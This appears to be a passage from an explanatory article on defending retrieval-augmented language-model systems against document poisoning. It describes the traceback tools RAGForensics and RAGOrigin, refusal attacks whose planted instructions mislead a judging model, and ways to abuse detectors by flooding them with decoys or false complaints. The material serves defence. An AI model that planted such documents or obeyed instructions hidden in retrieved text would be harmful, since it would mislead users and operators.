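Official guidance mostly concerns limits and oversight. NIST's 2025 taxonomy suggests that designers who expose a model to untrusted sources should assume attacks through those sources are possible, and restrict what the model can do with what it reads. The 2025 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, advises operators to check data sources, audit the document store for poisoning and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

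For trading, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms using AI agents consider human oversight, records of what agents do and limits on their actions. Older rules for automated trading already help. Since 2010, the US has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset limits or look like errors. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. None of this guidance sets an acceptable false-positive rate for a poisoning detector, so the operator must set one based on its own costs.

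### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A user's complaint about a wrong answer can be a good starting point for finding and removing a planted document. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a system that begins with the question and the wrong answer.

Suppose a user reports that the assistant named Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. RAGForensics retrieves the five documents closest to the question and asks a language model to judge separately whether each one supports the answer "Tim Cook", regardless of whether that answer is correct. It sets aside the documents that do and retrieves five again from the rest. It stops when it has found five that don't support the reported answer.

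Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three question sets. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. The results were nearly as good when the attacker added the correct answer to each planted document, or a sentence claiming that the document supported that answer.

RAGForensics does much worse when the attack makes the assistant refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same team, RAGForensics missed most of the planted documents in four attacks of this kind. The paper attributes this to instructions in the documents that mislead the judging model.

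The newer system, RAGOrigin, ranks the stored documents by similarity to the question. It has the assistant answer from the top five, then from the next five, and so on, rather than asking a model to judge each document. It stops when half of the groups tried have not produced the wrong answer. If the first two groups produce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines those 20 documents.

It then gives each document three scores:

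- how similar its embedding is to the question's
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the document
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the document and the question

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the documents into two clusters. It treats the cluster with the higher average as planted. The table compares the two systems on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with five planted documents per question.

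| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents missed, false-answer attacks | 0–1% | 0% |
| Planted documents missed, refusal attacks | 54–87% | 0% |
| Genuine documents wrongly flagged | 0–6% | 0–3% |
| Refusal attacks that still work after removal | 56–93% | 0% |

RAGOrigin took about two seconds per wrong answer on a machine with eight powerful processors, and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the commercial model.

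A false-positive rate of 3% is low enough here because the search starts from a complaint, which narrows it to a small set of documents that probably contains the planted ones. If half of the documents examined are planted, about 97% of those that RAGOrigin flags will be planted. A 3% false-positive rate would be far too high for screening a million items.

RAGOrigin works only if an attack caused the wrong answer. It splits documents into two clusters and flags the higher-scoring one, so it would flag something even if the model had made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged documents and asking again. If the wrong answer remains, it probably came from the model. If it disappears, the documents still may not have been planted. Removing an old page that names ACME's previous finance chief would make the wrong answer disappear, just as removing a planted page would,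 so someone has to look at the page before calling it an attack.

Traceback also comes too late for the first victim, and a traveller who rang a scammer's number may never report it. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers instead of a chosen one. Users of a sentiment score have no particular answer to report, so the operator has to rely on logs of which items went into each score. It can then remove the planted items and recompute the score, but it can't take back an order that a trading program has already placed.

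### Turning the detector against true reports

An attacker who knows that a system has a detector can try to exploit it, most simply by causing false alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send so much junk that the operator switches the detector off. Overloading the reviewers may be enough. If an attacker adds 1,000 decoys to the 195 alarms a day that one person could just manage, that person can check only a fifth of the total. If they check in random order, they would miss 76 of the 95 correct alarms.

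A subtler attack makes true reports look coordinated so that the system suppresses them. Suppose ACME has recalled a product. Of 200 genuine posts about the company, 40 discuss the recall, with an average rating of −0.8, and the other 160 average +0.3. The overall score is +0.08. Someone who wants to hide the recall then plants 100 more posts about it, worded like the genuine recall posts and rated −0.8.

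| What the system does | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.21 |
| Counts the 100 planted posts as one | +0.08 |
| Removes all 140 posts about the recall | +0.30 |

The attacker has planted only copies of bad news about ACME. If the detector can't separate the copies from the originals, it removes both, and the company looks better than before the attack. An attacker can use the same trick against a competitor by having obviously fake accounts praise its product, which may get the genuine praise removed too.

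An attacker can also use false complaints to get accurate documents removed. RAGForensics looks for documents that support the reported answer and instructs its model to ignore whether the answer is true. If ACME's publicist reports a correct answer about the recall as wrong, RAGForensics would flag the accurate pages. Zhang and colleagues assume that users report wrong answers honestly, which is reasonable for a first test but not for a public feedback button. An operator should check that a reported answer is actually wrong before removing anything, and should keep removed documents so that it can restore them.

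For coordinated posts, the safest rule is to penalise the accounts, not the claim. The operator can exclude the suspicious accounts and see what support is left. In the ACME example, the 40 customers and probably a notice on the company's own site would still report the recall, so the claim should count for as much as it did before the planted posts arrived. Identifying the suspicious accounts is difficult when the planted posts closely resemble the genuine ones, and the accounts' age and history may then be more useful than the text. The operator can also have someone read a random sample of what the system removed each day. If 20 of 100 sampled items are genuine, the detector is deleting many true reports, whether or not an attacker is causing it to.
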